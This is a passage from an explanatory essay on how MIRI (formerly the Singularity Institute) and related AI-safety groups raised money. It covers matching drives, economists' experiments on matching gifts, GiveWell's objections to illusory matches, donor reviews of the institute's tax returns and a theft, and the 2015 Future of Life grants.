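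For a charity right at the 10% threshold with three such donors, small gifts must make up 4% of the total. A further $100 in small gifts could therefore allow the charity to accept another $2,400 from the rich donors without falling below the threshold. This matters only if the rich donors want to give more and the charity is close to the threshold, which is roughly the situation the institute described in 2011. It also gives a sponsor a good reason to offer a match even if he would have donated anyway, because the match may attract the small gifts the charity needs to keep its status.

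The pressure to show public support had probably eased by 2013. MIRI raised about $1.66 million in the year to February 2014, and just over half came from Thiel, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who gave $525,000 in a cryptocurrency. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. If each of their gifts fell under the limit, about half of the year's income would have counted as public support. This is only a rough indication, because the real test averages over five years. But even 2% of that one year's income is about $33,000, so a $5,000 gift from one of Thiel's new large donors would have counted in full.

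### The 2015 drive without a match

In July 2015 MIRI dropped matching from its summer fundraiser. MIRI explained in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had doubted whether matching worked. It acknowledged that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not others did, and said that matches drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors instead of to its work. Soares (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who would normally sponsor a match were donating directly.

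This was unusually candid for a charity that had just spent years offering to double people's gifts. If most large donors would have given regardless, many donors to the earlier drives had added only their own money. Hearing this at the time would have taken away a reason to feel that their gift was worth twice as much, but would otherwise have done them little harm.

In place of the match, MIRI (2015) set five targets and described what it would do at each.

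| Target | What MIRI told donors it would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep current operations going with a year's money in reserve, and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to about ten core researchers and possibly hire specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5 million | Hire someone to recruit leading mathematicians, and make its job offers more competitive |
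| $3 million | Hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments, improve equipment, and build up reserves |
| $6 million | Start further research teams working on AI alignment from different angles |

MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) presented the institute's rate of growth as the donors' choice. Donations still went to general support, but donors could now see what additional money was meant to fund. The 2010 earmarks had not shown this for the institute as a whole. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the targets for this reason.

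MIRI's plans became vaguer as the sums grew. When a reader asked under *MIRI’s 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015) what second approach to alignment MIRI would pursue with $6 million, Soares replied that it had several candidates and had not chosen one. This hardly mattered to most donors, since $6 million was far out of reach. The uncertainty about what a gift would fund between two targets was a more practical problem. MIRI passed $500,000 with about a week left and told donors that further gifts would help it carry out more of its plans for the $1.5 million level, but it did not specify which ones.

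The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400, and was MIRI's largest up to that point. The summer 2013 drive had raised $400,000, including the sponsors' money. Dropping the match evidently did not ruin the drive, but the increase is hard to attribute to the new design, because interest in AI risk had grown quickly after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Elon Musk had also since given $10 million for safety research.

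The targets did make it easier to check whether MIRI had done what it said it would. Looking back on the year, MIRI reported that it had passed the first two targets and begun the faster growth it had described for them. A donor could compare that account with the number of researchers on MIRI's staff, which is much easier than judging their findings.

During the drive, one donor who had already given about $15,000 offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, an odd amount that made the qualifying gifts easy to spot. He wrote that he was unlikely to donate this extra money soon if nobody took up the offer. Other donors claimed all five matches, for a total of $5,005. He had disclosed more about what would happen to unmatched money than the institute usually did when announcing its own challenges.

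MIRI again used fundraising targets without a match that winter, according to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015). In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), however, it invited donors to use a $1 million match that three outside sponsors were offering to MIRI and nine other groups.

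## Whether a matching offer raises more money, and whether the match is real

MIRI dropped matching in 2015 partly because of doubts about whether it worked. By then economists had run several field experiments in which a charity sent the same appeal to randomly chosen groups of people and added a matching offer to some of the letters. The experiments found that matching had different effects on how many people gave, how much of their own money they gave, and what they gave after the match ended.

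### Matches compared with ordinary appeals

Fundraising consultants advise charities that a match attracts donors and that a higher match rate attracts more. Karlan and List tested this advice in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2006), using 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil liberties organisation. A third got the ordinary fundraising letter. The rest got the same letter with an added paragraph, in which a "concerned fellow member" offered to match their gifts at 1x, 2x or 3x.

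| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Given per 1,000 letters | With the match added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $45.54 | $813 | $813 |
| 1x | 2.1% | $45.14 | $937 | $1,870 |
| 2x | 2.3% | $45.34 | $1,026 | $3,080 |
| 3x | 2.3% | $41.25 | $938 | $3,750 |

Together, the match letters raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and donors' own gifts per letter rose by 19%. The average gift did not increase, so the extra money came from extra donors. The increase in donors is statistically significant, but the increase in money is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Match rates above 1x made no clear difference, and neither did the cap, which ranged from $25,000 to $100,000 in the letters that stated one.

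The 19% increase amounted to only about $5,100 more from donors than the same number of ordinary letters would have raised, while the sponsors owed about $64,600 at the advertised rates. If the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money, the organisation gained both sums, nearly all of it from the sponsors. If they would have given the money anyway, the match gained the organisation only the $5,100.

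Some groups responded much more than others. The match raised donations per letter by about 55% among people whose past gifts were under $35, but had no clear effect among people who had given more. It also raised donations by 55% in states that George W. Bush won in 2004 and not at all in states he lost. Karlan and List could not explain this by income, education or the organisation's local activity. They suggested that liberals in conservative states may feel a stronger bond with a fellow member who offers money. This is plausible, but their data could not test it.

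### Matches compared with gifts already made

Donors learn from a matching offer that their dollar will bring in another and that a wealthy sponsor thinks the cause deserves it. Comparing match letters with ordinary letters can't separate the effects of these two facts. In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) separated them by adding a letter that announced a lead gift, a large donation that the sponsor makes regardless of what others do.

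The researchers worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which in June 2006 asked its customers to support a project introducing disadvantaged children to opera. About 14,000 people got one of four letters. One did not mention a donor, one announced that a donor was giving €60,000, and the other two offered to use that donor's money to match gifts, up to the same €60,000.

| Letter | Average gift | Average received, with the match |
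|---|---|---|
| No sponsor mentioned | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| 0.5x match | €101 | €151 |
| 1x match | €92 | €185 |

Between 3.5% and 4.2% of people gave, depending on the letter, and these differences were too small to rule out chance. Telling people about the lead gift raised the average donation by more than three quarters, but using it to match donations removed much of that increase. Some donors probably had in mind a total they wanted the project to receive. Someone who wants the children to have €130 needs to give only €65 if the sponsor doubles it.

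This helps explain why a match can look good in one experiment and poor in another. Like the civil liberties group's match, the opera's 1x match did better than a letter with no sponsor, but it did worse than a plain announcement of the same €60,000. If the sponsor will give the money either way, the organisation should therefore announce it as a gift. If the sponsor will give it only as a match, Huck and Rasul conclude that the organisation should accept, since the project still receives more than it would without a sponsor.

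A smaller Canadian experiment had a similar result. In June 2004 the Sierra Club's chapter in British Columbia sent out four versions of an appeal for environmental education, each to 750 supporters. Rondeau and List (2008) report in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* that the ordinary letter, with a goal of $5,000, raised $1,375 from 30 people. A letter announcing that a donor had already committed $2,500 of the $5,000 raised $1,620 from 37 people, and one offering the $2,500 as a 1x match raised $1,235 from 36.

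These differences could easily be due to chance, since the lead over the ordinary letter was only seven donors and $245. The clearest result, which did not involve matching, was that the average gift fell from $45.83 to $27.79 when the club asked for $2,500 instead of $5,000 and mentioned no sponsor. None of the four appeals reached its goal, and the letters had promised refunds if that happened.

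Rondeau and List also ran a version in the laboratory, where each student divided $12 between a private account and a group fund. The students knew exactly what the fund would pay them, so they could learn nothing about its value from a sponsor's contribution. On average, they contributed $7.53 with no sponsor, $6.84 with a lead gift and $5.76 with a match. These results fit the idea that a lead gift increases donations in the field mainly because donors take it as a sign of quality.

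Steffen Huck has since run further experiments with other colleagues, summarised in *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*. He still prefers lead gifts for most donors. If a charity has to offer a match, he recommends matching only gifts above a threshold, perhaps one set just above each donor's previous gift, so that people can't use the match as a reason to give less. He makes an exception for poor donors, because in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan a match raised total giving by 37%. Huck attributes this to people with little money being more sensitive to the price of giving.

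### Giving after the match ends

A successful match may still cost the charity money later. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, could follow the same people over time because every student at the University of Zurich decided each semester whether to give to two funds. The requested gift was 7 Swiss francs for the fund that lent money to students in difficulty and 5 for the fund for foreign students.

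For the winter semester of 2002–03, the university told 600 randomly chosen students that an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds. More of them gave that semester, but in the three semesters after the match they gave less often than other students, and the fall outweighed the earlier rise. If students had only brought their gifts forward, the total would have stayed the same, so something else must have put them off. They may have concluded from the match that few others were giving, or come to see an unmatched gift as a bad deal.

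The setting was unusual because most students already gave to both funds and could not give more, so a match had little room to help. The students without a match had also given slightly more in the past, which could make the later fall look larger than it was. Meier's study is still a useful corrective to the other experiments, which counted only the gifts made in response to one appeal.

### How far the results apply to AI safety donors

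None of these donors were giving to AI safety. They mostly gave small sums in response to a letter, and Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000. MIRI's donors gave far more on average, many had read its work for years, and some knew the sponsors personally. Such donors would have learned little about the institute's quality from the news that Jaan Tallinn was backing it.

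The results for small donors probably carry over best. A match seems to bring in people who give small amounts, and an organisation with a few rich backers needs such gifts to keep its status as a public charity. There is much less reason to think a match persuades someone to give $5,000 instead of $3,000. Thiel's 3x offer to MIRI may have done so, but it applied only to gifts of at least $5,000, which made it more like the threshold match Huck recommends than the 3x letters in the American experiment.

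Giving may be more likely to fall after a match in AI safety than it was in Zurich. The Singularity Institute ran matching drives so regularly that donors could often expect another within months, which gave them a reason to wait.

The experiments counted gifts to one organisation and could not show whether the money came from the donor's spending or from other charities. Someone who has already decided to give $10,000 to AI safety this year may respond to a match by moving $2,000 from one research group to another. The group with the match would report a success, although AI safety as a whole would have received no extra money from that donor.

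### The objection that matches mislead donors

In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell had donors who planned to give six-figure sums to its top charities and would almost certainly have agreed to call their gifts a match. GiveWell expected a match to raise more money but declined to offer one. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* explains that it would feel dishonest to tell people they could double their gift when the large gift "was going to happen anyway".

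GiveWell called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm, because it is the easiest kind to offer and donors seldom ask. It described two other kinds, in which the sponsor's condition is real. In coordination matching, a project needs a fixed sum and the sponsor will pay part of it only if others supply the rest. In influence matching, the sponsor holds money back to draw other people's gifts towards a favoured charity.

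Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has written about matching since 2013, describes illusory matches at his own workplace in *Participating in Donation Matching* (2016). Groups of employees sponsored charities each year and put up signs with phrases like "double your impact", although most of them would have donated regardless. He describes a more extreme case in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*. A foundation has decided that a charity should receive $5 million. It offers a 1x match of up to $2.5 million and privately plans to fill any remaining gap. If others give $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million as a match and $3 million afterwards. If others give $2 million, it pays $2 million and then $1 million. Either way, the charity receives $5 million. The second million from donors reduced the foundation's total contribution by a million, so the marginal match was minus one,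 even though the foundation kept its promise to match every dollar.

An illusory match can do harm even when the charity is good and the sponsor pays, because a donor may choose the matched charity over one they think is better. If a donor believes that charity B does 50% more good per dollar than charity A, and A advertises a 1x match, A looks like the better choice. If the match is illusory, a donor who chooses A gives up a third of the good their money could have done.

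### Disclosure and conditional matches

The simplest reply is to offer the match and tell donors the truth about it. Kaufman did this in *Donation Matching* (2013), offering to match up to $20,000 in gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation, and up to $2,000 per donor. He stated that any money left over would go to the same charity and that the match was therefore a "donor illusion". His offer shows that a sponsor can make the disclosure in two sentences. Four days later he had sent $400 to match gifts from two people, but he was one blogger with a small audience, so this isn't evidence that honesty puts donors off.

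Kaufman also defends matches among his colleagues. He thinks most of them don't care what the sponsor would otherwise have done and take the match as an invitation to give together. He sees nothing wrong with joining in, provided sponsors answer honestly when asked. This seems reasonable among colleagues, who can easily ask each other. It is a weaker defence of a match on a charity's website, where most readers will never ask and the charity chose the wording.

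A sponsor who would give anyway can more easily make the gift and challenge others to do the same. Kaufman recommends this because it is honest, and the opera experiment suggests it may also raise more money.

Others have tried to make the sponsor's gift depend on what other donors give. A donor who had pledged to a match for CFAR in the winter of 2014 reported that the drive fell just short of its target, so he would reduce his donation in proportion and probably save the rest. By 2020 GiveWell had decided to offer matches too, and published the steps it would take to check them. It would ask sponsors for an additional gift, compare the offer with their past giving, accept only as much as other donors had matched, and return the rest.

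In *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), Kaufman found this much better than the usual practice but still too trusting. A sponsor can sincerely say that a gift is additional and be wrong, or can get the unmatched money back and give it to a similar charity. He suggested that GiveWell refuse a fraction of the gifts and check whether the sponsors spent the money on something about as good. Few charities could afford to turn away money as an experiment, so donors will usually have to rely on the sponsor's word.

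If donors respond to fully conditional matches, sponsors have a reason to threaten to waste money they would otherwise have given freely. Guy Srinivasan had planned to spend the unmatched part of his pledge to the Singularity Institute on a party, and he asked under GiveWell's post whether that would satisfy GiveWell. He admitted it felt a little like extortion, and GiveWell agreed. To avoid encouraging such threats, GiveWell advised donors to ignore matches of every kind. Vipul Naik objected in the comments that the sponsor pays in full for this influence over other donors, much like a supplier who offers a charity half-price goods. He has a point about any single gift, since the charity does get the extra money, but GiveWell was more worried about how sponsors would behave in future.

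A sponsor may also have a sincere reason to wait and see what others give. Brian Tomasik described a donor who plans to split a fixed sum among several charities, has no strong view about the shares, and sets them according to other people's gifts. Another commenter, Stephen Weinstein, imagined a rich donor who wants to fund things that ordinary people use and treats their small gifts as evidence. Such matches are real, even though the sponsor isn't making a threat. But because the match itself attracts gifts, a sponsor would learn more about what donors value from what they gave before hearing of the offer.

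### What a match adds to a small gift

A donor usually can't tell which kind of match is on offer, but can make a rough estimate of what it is worth. Suppose someone adds one dollar to a drive with match rate r. The sponsor pays r dollars on that gift only if everyone else's gifts, counted over the whole drive, leave part of the cap unfilled. Let p be the chance of that. Even then, the sponsor might have given the recipient the unmatched money anyway, so let q be the chance that the sponsor would not have done so in a drive that fell short. The donor's dollar then brings the recipient, on average,

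expected match = r × p × q

The formula holds for a gift small enough to fit under the cap and leave other people's giving unchanged. The table applies it to a $100 gift with a 1x match, for a donor who estimates q at 0.4.

| Drive | p | Calculation | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to fill the cap | 0 | $100 × 1 × 0 × 0.4 | $0 |
| In doubt | 0.5 | $100 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | $20 |
| Sure to fall short | 1 | $100 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 | $40 |

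When a drive is sure to use up its matching fund, an extra gift releases no more matching money, even if the sponsor is honest. The opera's sponsor seems to have been sincere, but the mailing to 25,000 people brought in over €120,000 and used up the sponsor's €60,000, so one more gift would probably have released nothing. A match makes the most difference to a donor's gift when the drive is going badly, but few charities would advertise that a drive is going badly.

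A 3x match would triple the sums in the table if p stayed the same, but p would fall because the sponsor's money would run out sooner.

For most of the Singularity Institute's matches, both chances look low, since the drives usually filled and most of the large donors would have given anyway. For a donor who put p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, a 1x match would have added $2 to a $100 gift.

The formula can't fall below zero, so it doesn't fit Kaufman's foundation, which gave a dollar less for each dollar donated. It also doesn't fit coordination matching, where the sponsor pays everything or nothing. Suppose a sponsor will give $100,000 if others raise $900,000, and a donor thinks the total from others is equally likely to land anywhere between $800,000 and $1 million. A $1,000 gift then has a 1 in 200 chance of bringing in the $100,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. That averages $500 if the sponsor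 keeps to these terms.

Even when a match brings a charity money it would not otherwise have received, that money may be diverted from another grant. In late 2013 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, offered $5 million to match gifts to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. In a survey, the writer Ben Kuhn asked people how much more GiveDirectly would have received if they had given $10 in a drive that raised $4.5 million. He thought the right answer was $20, since Good Ventures apparently meant to give only as much as other donors did. Kaufman agreed but pointed out that the foundation would otherwise have kept the matching $10 for a later grant that it considered about as valuable. A donor who shared the foundation's values would therefore have gained little from the match.

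To correct for this, let v be the good that a dollar would do in the sponsor's alternative use, as a fraction of the good it does with the recipient. The value of the expected match is then

r × p × q × (1 − v)

If v is 0.75, the $20 in the doubtful drive is worth $5 to the donor, and the $40 in the failing drive is worth $10. If the sponsor would have funded something better, v is above 1 and the match does harm. In AI safety v may often be high, because a sponsor who doesn't fund one research group may well fund another. A donor who thinks the sponsor's other choices are poor has more reason to take up the offer.

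Employers' matches can be much more valuable. Tomasik mentioned that Microsoft would match up to $12,000 a year in an employee's gifts to any American charity. If the company would otherwise keep the money, or spend it on something the employee values little, v is close to zero and the match nearly doubles the gift. This assumes that the company has not fixed the total in advance. If it has, a match for one employee leaves less for the others. Kaufman lists a match on his own donations page only when the funder will match gifts to any charity.

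## How donors examined the Singularity Institute, 2011 to 2012

The Singularity Institute never delivered the reporting system it had planned for its earmarked papers. In the spring of 2011, Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who had never given to the institute, used its tax returns to examine what it did with its money. He had promised to pay for someone to attend its summer camp on rationality and was wondering whether to give more, so he downloaded the returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. In April he posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), and asked readers to look for mistakes. A fuller version, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), followed soon after.

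US charities file a public return called Form 990 with the IRS every year. It lists a charity's income, spending, assets and officers' pay. Smaller charities can file a shorter version, as the institute did for 2008.

### What the tax returns showed

Reinhart began with four guesses about the institute's finances, and all of them turned out to be wrong.

| What Reinhart expected | What he found |
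|---|---|
| The institute was losing money | It had a surplus every year except 2008 |
| The Singularity Summit was losing money | It roughly broke even, then made a surplus in 2010 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder, earned about $70,000 | The return for 2009 gave $95,550 |
| Many small donors supported the institute | A few large donors supplied most of its income |

In 2007 Peter Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave the institute a total of $323,000. Its reserves would not have covered a year's spending, so losing a major donor would have forced it to cut back.

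Reinhart judged the institute's use of money "highly efficient", largely because officers' pay had fallen while its programmes had grown. This is decent evidence that the leaders weren't enriching themselves, but it doesn't show that the programmes worked. For 2009 the institute listed $83,934 of spending beside a note that Yudkowsky had finished a long series of LessWrong posts and was turning them into a book. A donor could use this to estimate what the posts had cost, but not to tell whether they had made AI less dangerous. Reinhart saw this problem and asked how donors would verify the value of the institute's core research in the coming years.

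Reinhart at first misread the same entry. Charities report programme spending and officers' pay in different parts of the form, and the same salary can appear in both. His draft treated the $83,934 as an extra payment to Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, which brought Yudkowsky's apparent income for 2009 to about $180,000. A reader who had donated before called this the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary, and that the payroll company had counted a month of his 2010 pay in 2009. Reinhart corrected the draft the same day.

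He also found that the institute had started 2006 with $70,179 less than its previous return implied. He thought it had probably left some programme spending, listed at $72,000, out of its closing balance for 2005, which is plausible. He also argued that the money was not missing because the later returns were consistent, but they all started from the lower balance, so they would have been just as consistent if someone had taken the money in 2005. Bank records, which donors don't get to see, could have settled the question.

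Tax returns are also slow to appear. When Reinhart published his review, the latest return covered 2009, so a donor considering the summer 2011 match had official figures that were well over a year out of date.

### The theft of $118,803

In its tax return for 2009, the institute reported a theft of $118,803. That was about 22% of that year's budget and more than the $100,000 sponsors put up for the 2010 research challenge.

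The institute had not kept the theft secret. In December 2009, the month the challenge opened, president Michael Vassar wrote in an email that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that pending legal action limited what he could say. It is unclear whether the email went only to donors or also to newsletter subscribers.

Readers of *SIAI Fundraising* worked out some of the remaining details. The institute had given a contractor access to its accounts, and an early police report listed the loss as $51,000, less than half the eventual figure. In the spring of 2011 the criminal case was still open and the institute had recovered little of the money. It had chosen to press criminal charges instead of suing, to deter others.

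The institute had also tightened its controls. Board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. Three of the five members were major recent donors, so a few large donors could see individual payments while other donors had to wait for the tax return. Those other donors learned about the new controls in comments under Reinhart's posts, after asking. The criminal case may have prevented the institute from describing the theft in detail, but the institute could presumably have published a paragraph about its new controls.

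### Whether the institute needed more money

GiveWell was also looking at the institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but that he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell, 2010). In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and others from the institute.

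According to Karnofsky's notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Roughly four fifths of that went to four full-time salaries, which totaled $226,000, and to the fellows, who cost about $15,000 a month. The institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money, and was told that it had no immediate plans for more funding. It was thinking about better living and working space, and Vassar wanted to set up a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. A project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute was still doing the preparatory work.

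This was an odd answer from an organisation that had closed a $250,000 matching challenge weeks earlier and would seek another $250,000 that summer. A charity can make good use of money it has no plans for, and the institute wanted a small surplus in case it met someone worth hiring, but that hardly explains why donors needed to give by a particular date.

A defender of the institute later complained that Murray ran a student programme and knew little about the institute's funding needs, and that nobody in charge had seen the notes before publication. The second complaint seems wrong, because Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, commented on the notes and added a figure for the institute's 2009 receipts. The answer about funding stayed in.

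### Karnofsky's case for withholding donations

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute. Much of the LessWrong post concerned his view that the institute's approach to AI might increase the danger. He also told donors that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He did not want donors to withhold everything, because he thought the case for some funding was stronger than the case for as much as the institute already had.

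His doubts about the organisation came mostly from its public record. He had read a large share of its writing without finding clear answers to his main objections, and he saw few impressive endorsements. Staff seemed to spend most of their time on rationality training, LessWrong posts and other work besides AI research. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls and thought the institute had not explained it satisfactorily. He welcomed its new strategic plan and monthly updates, but apart from basic tasks such as redesigning the website, he found only vague goals such as publishing more papers.

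Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund for donors who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction but shared his doubts. Donors give money irrevocably to this kind of account, which is held at a charity, and later recommend grants from it. They would still be committed to giving the money away, and the institute would have a reason to improve so that it could receive the money.

Karnofsky was fairly specific about what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. He also wanted stronger endorsements, such as a public statement from Thiel agreeing with the institute's specific arguments. Thiel gave it a lot of money, but Karnofsky suspected that Thiel simply liked ambitious technology. Objectively impressive achievements would also help. In 2011 Karnofsky had suggested commercial products in harmless areas such as translation and speech recognition,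 but the institute worried that publishing knowledge useful for building advanced AI could be dangerous.

A successful translation program would have shown that the staff were capable, but it would have been only indirect evidence that they could make AI safe. A reader of Reinhart's draft had proposed a cruder test, in which Yudkowsky would work half his time as an ordinary programmer so that donors could see what the market would pay him. Another reader objected that this wouldn't measure anything the institute was paying him to do. Karnofsky's test is better because it tests a whole team on a hard problem, but the same objection still partly applies.

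Some donors thought they didn't need this kind of evidence. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. Someone who believes this has little reason to read a tax return, since no theft or unfinished paper could reduce the chance of success to zero. But the argument would also justify giving to almost anyone with an ambitious enough goal. Karnofsky rejected it, as had the institute's representatives when he interviewed them.

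### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. He reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's critique and generally accepted its account of the institute's past competence, but argued that the institute was improving quickly.

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he listed basic things that the institute had neglected for years and was now doing:

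- keeping a donor database
- writing a strategic plan
- keeping logs of staff members' work
- bringing the staff together
- tracking expenses and monitoring funds
- following standard practice in management and bookkeeping

He wrote that these steps were "all literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

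Yudkowsky argued that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that a lack of money had not been the obstacle to many of them. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations, he said, had kept the institute going until it could afford to take a chance on someone like Muehlhauser.

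A good objection to withholding money is that if donors had stopped giving in 2010, there might have been no institute left for Muehlhauser to reform. But donors had supported it for about eleven years while it neglected tasks that cost very little, so steady funding was clearly not enough to get them done. The timing of the reforms doesn't settle the matter. Many of the changes came before Karnofsky's post, so it can't have caused them, but his earlier criticism may have helped, and the theft had prompted some of the monitoring.

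Muehlhauser published a full reply in July. He argued that reforming the institute would probably be easier than replacing it, since a new organisation would have to find its own donors and staff and learn the same lessons. He acknowledged that the institute's bad reputation was a disadvantage. The official replies came to 13,940 words, well under Karnofsky's limit. Karnofsky thanked him but maintained that an organisation with such a broad mission had to be unusually impressive. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky went on to lead, later gave MIRI grants.

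### An earmark for an audit

A reader using the name RobertLumley told a friend about the theft. The friend, who was studying accounting and finance, asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's accounts. When they could find no sign of an audit, he said he would never donate to an organisation without one. RobertLumley repeated this under Muehlhauser's reply.

A staff member answered that an outside accountant already prepared the institute's Form 990. Having an accountant prepare the form gives donors less assurance than an audit, in which an independent certified public accountant (CPA) tests the figures against the charity's records. The institute was interviewing bookkeepers to get its books ready for an audit, but it needed donations to pay for the work. Anyone seriously concerned could earmark a gift for "CPA audit", and the staff member would personally make sure it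 was spent only on the bookkeeping and the audit. The staff member was almost certainly Muehlhauser, since readers took their ideas for getting the audit done to him.

It was a fair response to the complaint, but it didn't include a price. In 2010 donors could see that the anthropics paper needed $5,960, but this time they could not tell whether $500 would pay for most of an audit or hardly any of it. The institute was already hiring a bookkeeper, so a gift for bookkeeping may only have freed money for something else.

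A gift for the audit itself was more likely to pay for something new. As another commenter explained, California requires an audit only when a charity's donations reach $2 million a year, and the institute was still below that level in early 2014. But someone who gives $500 towards an audit learns no more from it than someone who gives nothing, so small donors have a reason to wait for others to pay. Asking one large donor to fund it would have made more sense.

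Readers also looked for a free audit. The accounting firm Deloitte does unpaid work only for charities that already have a connection to the firm, and a reader with contacts there offered to look into it. Nobody in the discussion reported giving money for an audit, and it is unclear whether one took place.

### The cost of admitting a theft

Muehlhauser expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft. He knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody, because its leaders thought donors would punish it for the theft and give it no credit for honesty. A board member, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the board had discussed this and decided to report the theft anyway. The board didn't want secrets that someone could later expose, and it felt it owed donors the truth. It had also learned that a typical embezzler steals from many nonprofits before one is willing to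 accept the embarrassment and prosecute.

A charity can have a financial incentive to hide a theft. Suppose it would lose $50,000 in donations by admitting the theft, and $200,000 if it hid the theft and donors found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding it costs $20,000 on average, which is less than admitting it. Admitting it costs less only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Hiding a theft also carries a legal risk, because charities that file the full Form 990 must report whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets during the year. A charity that hides a large theft may therefore have to file a false return.

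Donors can reduce the temptation to hide a theft by being more suspicious of charities that don't report any. Suppose that 10 of every 100 small charities suffer a large theft and only two of them admit it. A donor who leaves one of those two for a charity picked at random from the other 98 has about an 8% chance of choosing one that hid a theft. The donor still has reason to worry about the charity that admitted its theft, since its controls definitely failed once. The donor can reasonably ask what has changed since then, and stop giving if there is no good answer.

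Another commenter thought the institute had suffered partly because it disclosed too little, leaving outsiders to guess what had happened and how it had responded. This seems right, because the institute had already accepted the embarrassment of reporting the theft, and a fuller account of its new controls would have done it little further harm.

### Whether the accounts encouraged donors

Openness won the institute some support. Three readers of *SIAI Fundraising* wrote that seeing the figures made them more likely to donate, and another reader's confidence grew after the final version. Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged. These people already read LessWrong, and most described an intention rather than a gift. But RobertLumley's friend ruled out donating, and one reader became less hopeful about the institute after reading GiveWell's notes.

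The reactions probably depended on what each person was worried about. Reinhart had expected an organisation that lost money, so a record of surpluses reassured him. The accounting student cared about financial controls, and the theft gave him good reason to doubt them.

A commenter under the July reply, apparently Muehlhauser, wrote that detailed explanations might lead existing supporters to give more because they understood the work better. But he worried it was closer to the truth that supporters had decided to give because they liked the organisation, and that each further explanation would mainly offer them something new to disagree with.

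## Money given for a research programme: the 2015 Future of Life grants and the Alignment Project

In the Singularity Institute's 2010 challenge, donors could pay for a single named paper, but most preferred to let the institute decide. Larger donors have since used an arrangement that requires less of them, in which they fund research on a subject, an organisation invites proposals, and reviewers choose the projects. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, ran an early call for proposals of this kind in 2015. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a much larger one, the Alignment Project, in 2025.

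### Elon Musk's gift and the 2015 call

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Soon afterwards Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it in a first call for proposals, which offered project grants to individuals and small teams, and centre grants to set up research centres on policy and forecasting.

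FLI funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. AI experts reviewed the first round of proposals, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. The winners included three projects on how AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour, one at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, a study of AI's economic effects, and a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy.

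Musk's terms affected which projects FLI could fund, even though the panel made the selection. Open Philanthropy, which also contributed to the call, explained that FLI had to pay out his money at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted roughly equal sums in each year of their project, so any project shorter than three years left some of the later money unused. The table shows what would happen if FLI gave a quarter of the first year's money to one-year projects and every project started at once.

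| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available from Musk | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Three-year projects | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $4.5m |
| One-year projects | $0.5m | $0 | $0 | $0.5m |
| Left over | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $1.0m |

Open Philanthropy and FLI partly worked around this by asking applicants to spread short projects over a longer period, and many agreed. For example, someone who wanted $90,000 for one year could take $30,000 a year for three years. This would suit a salaried professor better than someone who needed the grant to live on.

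### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

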